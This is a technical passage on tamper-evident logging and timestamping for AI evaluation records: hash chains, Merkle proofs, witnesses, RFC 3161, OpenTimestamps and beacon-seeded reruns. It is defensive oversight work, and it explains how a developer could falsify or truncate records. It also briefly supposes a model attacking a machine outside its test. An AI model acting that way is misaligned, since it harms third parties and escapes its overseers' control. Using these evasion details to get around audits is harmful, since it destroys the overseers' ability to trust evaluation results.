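Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines found that the order varies mainly because of batch size, as Willison (2025) reports. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times.

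The researchers released code that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the size of the batch. According to Morph, all the outputs then match, but full determinism adds about 34% overhead, partly because the software can no longer divide up each batch in the fastest way. If the cyber test took ten hours on the developer's chips, the deterministic version would take more than 13. A verifier with the same setup could then reproduce the model's answers word for word, which would also be evidence that those weights had produced them.

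This holds constant only the model's side of the test. A different type of chip or a new software version may still add numbers in a different order, and a practice server's response time may vary slightly between runs. Exact reruns are realistic for questions with written answers, but probably not yet for most long hacking tasks.

An inexact rerun can still expose a large fraud. If the model's true pass rate is about 31%, two honest runs of 2,000 attempts will differ by more than 57 passes by chance at most about 5% of the time. If the record showed 620 passes and the rerun produced 740, that would be strong evidence that the developer had altered the scores or that the two tests differed. The verifier could rule out a difference between the tests only if the manifest covered the prompts, settings and software as well as the weights.

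## Hash chains, Merkle trees and independent witnesses

A manifest suits a finished test. But the 2,000 transcripts of the cyber test arrive one at a time over many hours, and the developer can rewrite any of them until it publishes a digest of the manifest. The developer will also run many more tests over the years, and a verifier may want to know whether it has quietly altered or dropped an old one. A tamper-evident log addresses both problems by tying each new entry to all the earlier ones.

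### Hash chains

The simplest such log is a hash chain. It starts from a fixed value h₀, and each entry xᵢ gets the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

The latest value, called the head, depends on every entry so far and on their order. The table shows a chain of four transcripts, with invented digests shortened to four characters. The last column shows what the values would be if someone changed transcript 2 from a fail to a pass.

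| Transcript | Original result | Stored value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | fail | 9a07 | e35b |
| 3 | pass | 27d8 | 60f2 |
| 4 | fail | b16c | 1d94 |

If the editor leaves the stored values alone, the verifier recomputes H(h₁, x₂), gets e35b instead of 9a07, and finds the first mismatch at transcript 2. If the editor also replaces 9a07 with e35b, transcript 2 passes the check but transcript 3 fails it, because its stored value was computed from 9a07. Each replacement moves the mismatch to the next transcript. After the last replacement, the chain is valid again, but its head is 1d94, and anyone who recorded the original head, b16c, will notice the change.

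Chaining takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work in fields such as auditing and finance. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an ordinary list, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani also ran 2,000 trials, each on a new chain, with 500 trials for each of four changes: editing an event, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. The check caught every change.

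None of those trials covered an owner who changes an entry and then recomputes all the later values. At 22 microseconds per entry, the developer could rebuild a chain of 2,000 transcripts in under 50 milliseconds, and every link in the new chain would be correct. Nakrani acknowledges that the library cannot detect this by itself and leaves the remedy, depositing the head with an outside service, to future work. The perfect score is good evidence that the software catches accidents and clumsy intruders, but not that it would catch a dishonest record-keeper.

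A chain also doesn't show whether entries have been removed from its end. If the developer drops transcript 4, the other three still form a valid chain with the head 27d8. (Nakrani's 500 deletions presumably never removed the last event, because the check would have missed that.) This is a serious gap for evaluations. Suppose the model attacks a machine outside the test in attempt 1,950, and the developer stops the test. The developer could cut the log off after attempt 1,949 and say that the server had crashed.

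An outsider who already holds the chain's head and number of entries can detect whether the developer has rewritten the chain or cut entries off its end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, includes a function that returns the current head so that operators can store it elsewhere, and acknowledges that only such an outside copy exposes a rewrite of the whole chain. If the developer sends the outsider both values after every 100 transcripts, it can later rewrite or cut off at most the latest 100 without being detected.

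### Protecting what came before a break-in

The developer may be honest and still lose control of its server. Suppose an intruder takes over just after transcript 1,200. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, which means that such an intruder cannot alter the earlier entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieved this with a secret key that changes after every entry:

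1. The server shares a secret starting key A₁ with a trusted machine elsewhere, which could belong to an auditor.
2. For each entry i, the server extends the hash chain to hᵢ and computes a tag Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a keyed digest that only someone with the key can compute or check.
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

The intruder finds only A₁₂₀₁ on the server. Recovering A₁₂₀₀ from it would require finding a preimage of the hash function, so the intruder cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first 1,200 transcripts. The auditor, who has A₁, can compute every key and check every tag.

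Schneier and Kelsey stress that no method can protect entries written after the break-in, because the server will then record whatever the intruder wants. Their scheme can also leave earlier entries exposed. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik observe that an intruder will want to delete the latest entries, which may contain traces of the attack, and that neither Bellare and Yee's scheme nor Schneier and Kelsey's detects this if the entries have not yet reached the trusted machine. Checking only the newest tag is also risky, because the intruder could rewrite transcript 900, recompute the chain from there, and use the current key to make a valid tag for the new head. The old tags from 900 to 1,200 would no longer match, but someone would have to check them to notice.

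Ma and Tsudik's scheme folds each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log, then erases the individual tag. To drop the last 50 entries, an intruder would have to remove those entries' tags from the running tag, which is infeasible without the erased tags.

None of this restrains a developer that is dishonest from the start, since it can keep a copy of A₁ and remake every tag. A developer that turns dishonest two years later is restrained only if its server erased the old keys, which an auditor would struggle to confirm. Crosby and Wallach therefore rely on proofs that auditors demand from the logger, rather than on erased keys.

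### Merkle trees

Those proofs would be long with a hash chain. To prove that transcript 1 belongs to a chain of 2,000, the developer would have to supply all 1,999 later entries, or their digests if the chain links digests. A Merkle tree arranges the digests in pairs, so a proof needs only a handful of them.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for such a tree. For a log of seven transcripts, x1 to x7, it looks like this:

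```
                 root
              /        \
          k                l
        /   \            /   \
      g       h        i       j
     / \     / \      / \      |
    a   b   c   d    e   f     |
    |   |   |   |    |   |     |
    x1  x2  x3  x4   x5  x6    x7
```

The leaves are the digests of the transcripts, such as a = H(0, x1) and j = H(0, x7). Every digest higher up combines the two below it, so g = H(1, a, b), k = H(1, g, h) and root = H(1, k, l). The 0 or 1 is a single byte placed in front of the data. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, here four, and the right branch takes the rest. The same rule applies within each branch, so the number of entries alone determines the tree's shape.

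Suppose the verifier has the root and receives transcript 4. The developer proves that it is in the log by supplying three digests: c, g and l. This is an inclusion proof, and the verifier checks it from the bottom up:

1. d = H(0, x4)
2. h = H(1, c, d)
3. k = H(1, g, h)
4. root = H(1, k, l), which must equal the root the verifier already has

If the developer had changed transcript 4, d and everything computed from it would be different. To make the altered transcript fit, the developer would have to find a collision somewhere along the path. The developer can open a single entry without revealing anything about the other six transcripts except some digests.

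Each extra level doubles the number of transcripts a tree can hold but adds only one digest to the proof. The cyber test has 2,000 transcripts, which is between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, so a proof needs 11 digests of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes. (The last 16 transcripts are less deep in the tree and need only nine digests.) A hash chain would need about 1,000 digests on average, or 32 kilobytes, which is still manageable. With 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put the average for a chain at 40 million hashes, while their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

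### Why leaves and inner nodes have different prefixes

Without the 0 and 1 prefixes, two different logs could have the same root. For example, a log of four transcripts with hashes a, b, c and d would have g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d) and root = H(g, h). A log with only two entries, the 64 bytes of a followed by b and the 64 bytes of c followed by d, would have the same root because its entries also hash to g and h.

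Without prefixes to distinguish leaves from internal nodes, a developer could publish the root of the four transcripts and later insist that the log had held only two short files. Each file would consist of two transcript digests, which look like random bytes, so the developer could pass it off as encrypted data. With the prefixes, the first short file has the digest H(0, a, b), whereas g is H(1, a, b), so the two trees no longer match. The same ambiguity arises when software joins a salt to a message without marking where the salt ends.

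### What the tree cost in 2009

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree, which differs slightly from the one above, on 4 million log messages from thirteen of their department's servers. They replayed the messages 20 times to make 80 million. One processor core added 1,750 entries a second, so it could have logged the 2,000 transcripts in little more than a second. Signing a new root after every entry took 83% of the running time, and without signatures the core added 10,500 entries a second. The tree needed 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the 14 gigabytes of messages.

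The program produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries chosen at random from the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The prototype used SHA-1 and 1,024-bit signing keys, both too weak for a new log, and today's solid-state drives are far faster at random reads. An evaluation log would also be much smaller, since a developer logging 2,000 transcripts a day would need more than a century to reach 80 million.

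A Merkle tree holds only digests, so the developer can delete a transcript without breaking the tree, for instance when privacy law requires it. *aiAuthZ* does the same with a hash chain by erasing old content while keeping its digests. The verifier can still see that an entry existed, but not what was in it.

Crosby and Wallach also let the logger prove that it deleted only what a policy allowed. Each entry has a flag that marks whether the logger must keep it, and each node above records whether any entry below it is flagged. If the logger deletes a whole branch, the node at its top proves that nothing in it was flagged. When they kept only one server's messages, they could delete 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. For evaluations, somebody other than the developer should set the flags, because the developer could otherwise mark an embarrassing transcript as disposable from the beginning.

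### Proving that a log has only grown

The developer can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, so someone else must hold a copy of the root. The developer therefore publishes a tree head, a signed statement of the log's current size and root. In the format of Laurie and colleagues, the tree head also includes a timestamp, but this comes from the log operator's own clock and needs outside confirmation.

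Suppose the developer published a tree head after three transcripts and another after seven. The old root was H(1, g, c), since the third transcript had no partner yet. The developer now has to prove that the first three transcripts are the same in both logs. This is a consistency proof, and here it consists of c, d, g and l:

1. The verifier computes H(1, g, c) and checks that it equals the old root.
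2. It computes h = H(1, c, d), then k = H(1, g, h), then H(1, k, l), and checks that the result equals the new root.

Both calculations use the same g and c, which together fix transcripts 1, 2 and 3. If the developer had altered transcript 2 after publishing the old root, it would need one value of g for the first calculation and a different one for the second. The digests d and l cover the four new transcripts. The verifier does not need to see any of the seven transcripts.

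A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests. For the cyber test, that is at most 12 digests, or 384 bytes. An auditor who checks each new tree head against the previous one can then discard the previous one, because the new head commits to everything the old one did.

### Split views

Consistency proofs expose incompatible logs only if the same person sees both. A developer could present a split view by keeping one log with 620 passes for a regulator and another with 900 for a customer. As the two logs grew, each recipient would receive valid proofs for every entry and every update.

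Laurie and colleagues admit that a misbehaving log operator can get around all their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism prevents this. Requiring that trust would defeat the purpose of an evaluation log run by the developer.

One remedy is for readers to exchange tree heads, a practice called gossip. Two signed tree heads with the same size and different roots prove fraud. If the sizes differ, say 2,000 and 2,400, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the developer can't produce if the trees conflict. Crosby and Wallach note that not every auditor has to check every tree head, provided that some honest auditor does. The developer could also print its tree heads in a newspaper, so that everybody sees the same ones.

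Gossip depends on readers talking to each other. The regulator may not know who the customers are, and a customer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, so a split view shown to one isolated reader could last for years.

Witnesses, the independent parties that countersign a log, remove the need for readers to find each other. Each one follows the same steps:

1. It stores the latest tree head it has signed for the log.
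2. The developer sends it a new tree head and a consistency proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new tree head and stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it refuses.

The regulator and the customer then accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures. An honest witness that has signed the log with 620 passes will not sign the one with 900. The number of countersignatures matters, though. If verifiers require k out of n witnesses, a developer needs at least 2k − n dishonest ones to get two versions accepted, because two groups of k must overlap by that many. For five witnesses:

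| Countersignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |

If only two of the five witnesses have to countersign, the developer could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two others. Requiring all five gives the most protection, but a single offline witness then stops the log. Four of five is probably a sensible compromise. A careless witness can do the same damage as a corrupt one. If it restores its computer from an old backup and loses its record of the latest tree head, it may countersign a second version in good faith.

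Witnesses also do not help if the developer runs two logs under different names and keys, each properly countersigned. Every reader needs to know in advance which log is official, for example because the developer names it in a public policy or a regulator lists it.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines regularly exchange the current values of their hash chains and record the values they receive in their own logs. An attacker who wanted to rewrite one machine's history would then have to rewrite the others' as well.

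### Logs that already work this way

Certificate Transparency is the largest deployment of Merkle tree logs. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches for the site's identity. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for the bank to a criminal. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so the bank can look for ones it never requested.

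A log operator that accepts a certificate signs a promise to add it to the log within a fixed time. Major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Evaluation logs have no equivalent enforcer, though a regulator could perhaps become one by disregarding any test result that the developer had not logged before release.

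The specification by Laurie and colleagues is an experimental protocol, and the logs that browsers rely on mostly still use version 1 data formats. The next generation, Merkle Tree Certificates, will have witnesses built in. Each certificate authority logs everything it issues, other parties check the log and add their signatures, and a certificate consists of these signatures and an inclusion proof. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple's policy includes a rule on three cosignatures. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), certificate authorities should be able to offer the new certificates very early in 2027. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects Google's rollout to reach production by about the end of that year. If this goes to plan, countersigned logs will soon be routine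 infrastructure.

Even a well-run log can refuse submissions. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, describes a Certificate Transparency log that turned away most submissions for 30 minutes. A new source had raised traffic from about 20 submissions a second to between 100 and 400, and a badly tuned database could not keep up. The log kept every certificate it had accepted and added each one within its 60-second limit, but some gaps between tree heads were longer than 60 seconds. A developer that must log a result before a release should therefore send it to more than one log and retry if one refuses.

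Corruption is worse for a log than an outage. In 2021, a single bit flipped in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and the entries no longer hashed to the root that DigiCert had signed. DigiCert could not correct the root, because a second tree head that contradicted the first would have looked exactly like a split view. The log had to stop taking new certificates. Nobody had acted dishonestly, but nobody can tell an accident from fraud using the hashes alone. An operator can reduce this risk by recomputing the root on a second machine before signing it.

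Rekor is the Sigstore project's public log of software signatures. When a developer signs a model or a manifest with Sigstore's standard service, this creates a Rekor entry containing the digest and the signature but not the files. Anyone can look up the signatures made under a given identity, so a developer whose key or account had been stolen could spot signatures it never created. Version 2, generally available since October 2025, is cheaper to run and leaves dating signatures to separate timestamp authorities.

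SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an Internet Engineering Task Force working group that defines a common way to log signed statements about any product. Its architecture document was largely finished by late 2025. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed proof that the statement is in the log, so a verifier can check it years later without contacting the service. An evaluation manifest could be such a statement. However, SCITT provides only the format, not a log, and each service decides what to accept.

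### Who could run a log of evaluations

The developer could run its own log. This may be enough to prevent later changes if the log has good witnesses, but it achieves little without them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' actions, notes that people must still trust the operator when the operator controls an append-only log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into records of an agent's activity. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain was intact in every case because the false entries were already false when the harness wrote them. An outside log can reveal omissions and fabrications only if it receives information by another route, such as from a network monitor or the practice servers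 in the cyber test.

A regulator or a government AI institute could run a shared log for several developers. Either would have the authority to demand entries, but developers might hesitate to give one government a live view of their testing, and foreign customers might not trust the log. An industry body would have less authority and could be too close to its members. Developers could also use the existing log Rekor, but it has no rules about what an evaluation entry should contain.

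Witnesses are easier to recruit than operators, because a witness never sees a transcript and has to store only one tree head per log. Crosby and Wallach suggested that independent accounting firms could audit their clients' logs. Universities, insurers and safety institutes in different countries could also serve as witnesses. Rival developers would gain from exposing each other, but they might share an interest in keeping bad news from a regulator. A mixed group is safer than five witnesses of the same kind, particularly if one company pays them all.

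### What entry counts and times give away

A log can leak secrets even if every entry is a salted digest. Suppose the developer adds each transcript of the cyber test to a public log as soon as the attempt ends. A competitor would see 2,000 new entries over one weekend in March and could guess that a model was nearing release. Another 2,000 in April would suggest the developer had changed something and tried again. The gaps between entries would hint at how long the attempts took, and so at the speed of the model or the number of machines. The competitor doesn't need to see the entries, because every tree head includes the size of the log.

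The developer can hide most of this by keeping a private tree for each test and publishing only its root. A public log with one root a day would have about 3,650 entries after ten years. To prove that a transcript was included, the developer would supply up to 11 digests to reach the root of the test and up to 12 more to reach the root of the public log, at most 736 bytes in total. However, the public log would show only the day on which the developer committed to a transcript, and the developer could rewrite that day's transcripts until it published the root.

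Publishing a root only on days with a test still reveals when tests take place, so the developer should publish a value every day, using a dummy when there is no test. If a dummy is just 32 random bytes, though, the developer can claim that an inconvenient test was a dummy, and nobody can prove otherwise. Each dummy should instead be a salted commitment to a fixed phrase such as "no test today". An auditor can then ask the developer to open the entry for every day and explain any entry it cannot open as either a test or a dummy.

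## Timestamps from outside parties

A log shows the order of its entries, but the developer still chooses their dates. The developer could build a valid Merkle tree over a backdated test and sign the root with last month's date. To expose the backdating, an outside party has to timestamp the root.

### Linked stamps and random signers

Inventors used to prove the date of an idea with a notebook whose sewn, numbered pages a notary stamped regularly. Inserting a page would leave marks, but anyone can change a digital file without leaving a trace. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital replacement. A service could keep a dated copy of every file, but it could also read its clients' secrets or lose their copies. It is better for the client to send only a digest and get back a signed statement of the digest and the time. However, a corrupt service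 could still sign a false date to help a client.

Their first answer was to link each stamp to the previous ones. Suppose the developer's request is number 500.

1. The service signs a certificate with the number, the time, the developer's identity and its digest. The certificate also includes the time, client and digest of request 499, and a hash that leads back to earlier requests.
2. After the next request, the service tells the developer who made it.
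3. A verifier who doubts the date can ask client 501 for its certificate, which must contain the developer's digest, then ask client 502, and so on.

To backdate a file by a month, the service would have to insert the file's digest into certificates that other clients have already held for a month. It can't postdate a file either, because the certificate would need digests from requests that have not arrived yet. The service could still cheat by inventing a chain of fake clients so long that the verifier gives up checking it.

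The second answer needs no central service. The digest seeds a public random number generator, which picks k people from a directory, and the developer must get a dated signature from each of them. To cheat, the developer needs a digest that picks only corrupt people. If a fraction ε of the directory is corrupt, finding one takes about (1/ε)ᵏ tries, which is 2¹²⁸ when half are corrupt and k = 128. With 90% corrupt, the same protection requires about 840 signatures.

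Haber and Stornetta expected that a forger would also struggle to find a plausible document that produced a convenient digest. A salted commitment removes that obstacle, because the developer can get a new digest by changing only the salt. The developer could also fill the directory with invented people. The scheme needs signers who respond immediately, which may be why linking has had more commercial use.

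### Roots in the newspaper

Long chains of timestamps are tedious to check, and most timestamps matter only to their owners. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed combining many requests in a Merkle tree and advertising the root in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. With a million requests in the tree, each client needs to keep only its file and 20 digests.

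Haber and Stornetta founded Surety, which turned this into a business. Surety's *Our Technology* says the company publishes a summary hash in *The New York Times* every week. In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, one of the inventors says that every bit of the printed hash depends on every request since 1995. Verifiers need only the file, its certificate and a library copy of the newspaper, so they could still check the proof if Surety went bankrupt.

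The newspaper dates a file only to within a week, though. If the developer finished the test on Tuesday and released the model on Thursday, the verifier cannot tell from Sunday's paper which came first. For a more precise time, the verifier has to rely on the service's own records or on other clients' certificates.

### The RFC 3161 protocol

The common standard for digital timestamps, RFC 3161, uses the signed statement without the links. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify what passes between a client and a timestamp authority, the outside service that signs the digest and the time. For the manifest of the cyber test, it works like this:

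1. The developer hashes the manifest. It sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function and a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It must not examine the digest in any other way.
3. It returns a signed token, which might contain the following (with invented values):

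```
digest      SHA-256, 5d90...
time        08:00:14 UTC
accuracy    1 second
serial      48210377
policy      the authority's rules for issuing stamps
nonce       the number the developer sent
```

4. The developer checks the signature, the digest and the nonce, and stores the token with the record. The nonce shows that the answer is fresh, since someone in between could otherwise send back an old token for the same digest.
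5. Three years later, the verifier hashes the manifest again and compares the result with the token. It then checks the signature, and whether the authority's certificate was valid at the time.

The stated accuracy means that the authority in this example created the token between 08:00:13 and 08:00:15. If a second token with the same accuracy is timestamped 1.5 seconds later, the verifier cannot tell which came first, because the gap is less than the two accuracies combined. An authority can also mark its tokens to promise that they are always in the right order.

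The verifier has to trust that the authority has an accurate clock, keeps its key secure and is honest. If the clock is wrong, the authority issues wrong dates, although a developer that compares each token with its own clock will notice a large error. A thief who steals the key can sign tokens with any date, so after a theft the signature alone is not enough to trust a token from that key. A dishonest authority can backdate a token for a client that pays enough, without creating the contradictions that linking would produce.

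In case a key is stolen, Adams and colleagues suggest keeping an audit trail of all tokens or getting tokens from two authorities. Using two authorities also helps against bribery, because the developer would have to corrupt both. Signatures also become less trusted over time. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that in March 2027 Chrome will start rejecting certificates from authorities that sign with P-256, a very common algorithm.

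### Hash calendars

A service that publishes the roots of its hash trees can avoid depending on a signing key. The Estonian company Guardtime runs a system that builds a new tree every second. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) described this system after five years of operation.

1. The developer sends its digest to a nearby server, called a gateway.
2. Several layers of servers combine the requests from all customers into one Merkle tree for that second.
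3. The root becomes the newest leaf of the hash calendar, a second tree with one leaf for every second since the start of 1970.
4. The developer receives the path from its digest to that second's root.
5. The company periodically publishes the top hash of the calendar, for example in the *Financial Times*. The developer can then extend its path to the published value.

The leaf's position determines the time. In a calendar of eight seconds, numbered from 0, the path from the top to second 5 goes right, left, right. With right as 1 and left as 0, that is 101, or 5 in binary. A stamp for second 5 therefore can't be used as a stamp for second 3. The real calendar is less regular because it keeps growing, but its shape determines the time in a similar way.

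Guardtime set the depth of the tree for each second at 50 levels, enough for about 10¹⁵ stamps a second. In a test from Japan, most of the delay came from the network, including a round trip of about 0.27 seconds within the system. The timestamps are precise to one second, but a verifier relying on the newspaper has to wait for the next publication. Until then, the operator could rebuild the latest part of the calendar, and only customers' saved tokens and copies of the calendar would expose the change. After publication, a forger would need to break the hash function or replace the newspaper. The scheme also depends on the operator assigning each request to the correct second.

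### OpenTimestamps

Bitcoin can replace the newspaper. Its network adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block's 80-byte header contains the approximate time, the root of a Merkle tree of the transactions, and the hash of the previous header. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released OpenTimestamps in 2016 to make timestamping with Bitcoin free and simple. According to slides from the free-software conference SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use it.

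The developer's software appends a random number to the digest and hashes the result, so that the servers don't receive the original digest. An aggregation server collects everything it receives within a second into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a calendar server. After about a second, the developer has a provisional stamp, which relies on the calendar server to put the root into Bitcoin. A few hours later, a Bitcoin transaction records the root, and the developer can download the remaining hashing steps that link the file to the block header. The verifier starts with the file, repeats each step, and checks that the final value is in the block header.

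A provisional stamp depends on the calendar server, which could lose its data or shut down. The software uses two servers by default, but the developer should still download the full path as soon as it exists. After that, the stamp doesn't depend on either server, and neither server can forge a date. To backdate a stamp by a month, someone would have to redo a month of the whole Bitcoin network's computation and overtake the network while it kept computing.

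These timestamps are imprecise. Todd estimates that block times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. The stamps are free because one transaction can cover any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million of the archive's files this way.

All of these methods depend on the hash function. They differ in the other things a verifier has to trust:

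| Method | Wait for full proof | Precision | Cost | What the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 | One exchange of messages | The accuracy in the token | The authority's fee, if any | The authority's clock, key and honesty |
| Weekly newspaper | Up to a week | A week | A share of an advertisement | Newspaper archives |
| Hash calendar | Until the next publication | One second | The operator's fee | The operator until publication, then newspaper archives |
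| OpenTimestamps | A few hours | Two or three hours | Free | The Bitcoin network |

The developer can send the same digest to more than one service. An RFC 3161 token gives the exact time, and a Bitcoin timestamp would show if the authority that issued the token had misstated the time by more than a day.

### What a stamp proves

A stamp proves that a digest existed by a certain time and, if the hash function is sound, that the file did too. The file may be much older. Haber and Stornetta point out that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. A developer required to run a new test for a regulator in March could therefore stamp unused transcripts from January and present them as new.

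A timestamp also does not show who made the file. RFC 3161 forbids timestamping authorities from identifying the client in the token, and anyone who has a file can get it stamped. The developer can sign the manifest first and have both the manifest and the signature stamped, which shows that someone holding the developer's key had signed the manifest by that time.

A stamp also doesn't show that the contents are true. Todd gives the example of a colleague who denies having written something in an online chat a year ago. A stamped log of the chat wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who had foreseen the dispute could have stamped two conflicting logs and kept the useful one. The developer could likewise stamp one record with 620 passes and another with 900. RFC 3161 tokens and Bitcoin stamps don't reveal how many other records the developer has stamped, so the developer should also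 enter each stamped digest in a log with witnesses.

This kind of preparation works only if the cheat knows in advance what will matter. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that handles many documents every day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company stamps every document when it creates it, it will learn which ones to change only after it is too late. This argument probably applies to a transcript that nobody finds interesting until an accident two years later. It applies much less well to the pass rate, because the developer knows on the day of the test whether the number is inconvenient.

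### Adding an earlier limit

Bayer and colleagues state that a document can be proved no older than a certain time only if it reports something that nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper works this way, because nobody could have had that newspaper the day before. An ordinary timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain time, so using both places its creation between two dates.

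A randomness beacon is a public source of such values. NIST runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each output, or pulse, has a number, a time and a signature, and the pulses form a hash chain. A newer beacon, CURBy, gets its numbers from measurements of entangled photons. According to Quantum Computing Report, it succeeded in 99.7% of attempts in its first 40 days.

A beacon's operator could leak a value early, so the developer might hash the outputs of two beacons together. But the second operator could then wait for the first beacon's value and choose its own to influence the combined hash. To prevent this, each pulse in NIST's design also commits to the random bits of the next one. Beacon values are public, so NIST warns users not to use them as secret keys, and they are unsuitable as salts for the same reason.

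If the developer copies the 09:00 pulse into a transcript, this proves only that it finished that file after 09:00. It could have run the test in January and pasted the value in later. A better method is to let the pulse v determine part of the test. For example, the harness could use v to shuffle the 400 tasks, and compute a separate seed for each attempt:

seed for attempt j at task i = H(v, i, j)

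The order of the tasks is weak evidence by itself, because the developer could rearrange old transcripts to match. The seeds are much stronger evidence, because they affect which words the model chooses. If the inference software is deterministic, a verifier with the weights can rerun a few attempts with the right seeds and check whether the model produces the same words. Transcripts from January would almost certainly fail this test, because nobody knew the seeds then. Without deterministic software, the comparison is less conclusive, and if the model always picks the most likely word, the seed makes no difference.

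The developer should also name a future pulse in the manifest before the run. If it chose the pulse afterwards, it could try seeds from several of the 1,440 pulses issued each day and keep the result it liked best.

### A timeline for the cyber test

Suppose the 2,000 attempts take ten hours, or 200 an hour, and an RFC 3161 authority stamps each digest.

| Time | Event | What the developer can no longer do |
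|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Stamp on the manifest of weights, harness, settings, tasks, scoring rules and analysis code, which also names the 09:00 pulse | Rewrite the manifest to drop hard tasks or change the rules after seeing results |
| 09:00 | The beacon posts the pulse, and the run starts | Use transcripts from before 09:00, if the verifier can check the seeds |
| 10:00 to 19:00, every hour | Stamp on the root of the log so far | Edit, reorder or delete any transcript already in the log |
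| 20:00 | Stamp on the final root, with the scores and the 31% | Change a score or the pass rate |
| 21:00 | Publication | |

For example, the first stamp fixes the rule for scoring the 250 attempts in which the practice server crashed. If the rule in the manifest is to count crashed attempts as failures, the developer cannot switch to reporting 35.4% after seeing the results. The developer could still run a different model from the one in the manifest, and no stamp would detect that.

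The hourly stamps leave gaps. Suppose the model attacks a machine outside the test during an attempt that ends at 10:05. The next stamp is at 11:00, so the developer has 55 minutes to rewrite the transcript or cut the log back to the 200 entries it had at 10:00. Stamping every minute would take 600 requests and leave only about three transcripts open to change at any moment. Some gap always remains, because the developer's own software writes each transcript before anyone else can stamp it.

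OpenTimestamps would be a poor choice for the hourly stamps. Block times can be off by two or three hours, so the stamps might show little beyond the fact that all the transcripts existed by the next morning. OpenTimestamps would suit the final root, where a delay of a few hours matters less and an independent check on the authority is useful.

A single pulse also lets the developer work ahead. With ten times as many machines, the developer could finish all 2,000 attempts by 10:00, look at the results, and rerun the later ones before their stamps were due. If the harness takes a new pulse every hour, the seeds for attempts 201 to 400 do not exist until 10:00, so those transcripts must be produced between 10:00 and 11:00. The developer can then redo only the latest hour's work.

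Between 19:00 and 20:00, the developer can still change scores. A verifier can detect this by applying the stamped rules to the stamped transcripts, unless the grading depended on people or on another company's model.

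## Checking part of a record while the rest stays secret

Once an outside service has stamped the final root, the developer can prove the record genuine by handing over every file. It can also open only part of the record, or prove a statement about it without opening anything. The developer may prefer these options because the 620 successful transcripts contain working attacks, the system prompt may be a trade secret, and the tasks are much less useful for future tests once people have read them.

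### Opening one transcript

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one of the 2,000 transcripts along with at most 11 digests. But those digests can give away other transcripts. The inclusion proof for transcript 4 contains the digest of transcript 3, which may be just a one-line refusal to attack the server. Anyone could hash likely refusals until one matched. The developer therefore computes leaf j as

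H(0, rⱼ, j, xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the transcript, j is its number and rⱼ is a fresh 256-bit salt. To open transcript 4, it hands over x₄, r₄ and the inclusion proof. The verifier recomputes the leaf and then the root, and learns nothing about the other 1,999. The number j stops the developer from using one leaf for two attempts. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving what a commercial model wrote, builds leaves in much the same way, from a type label, an address, a salt and the data.

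### Withholding part of a transcript

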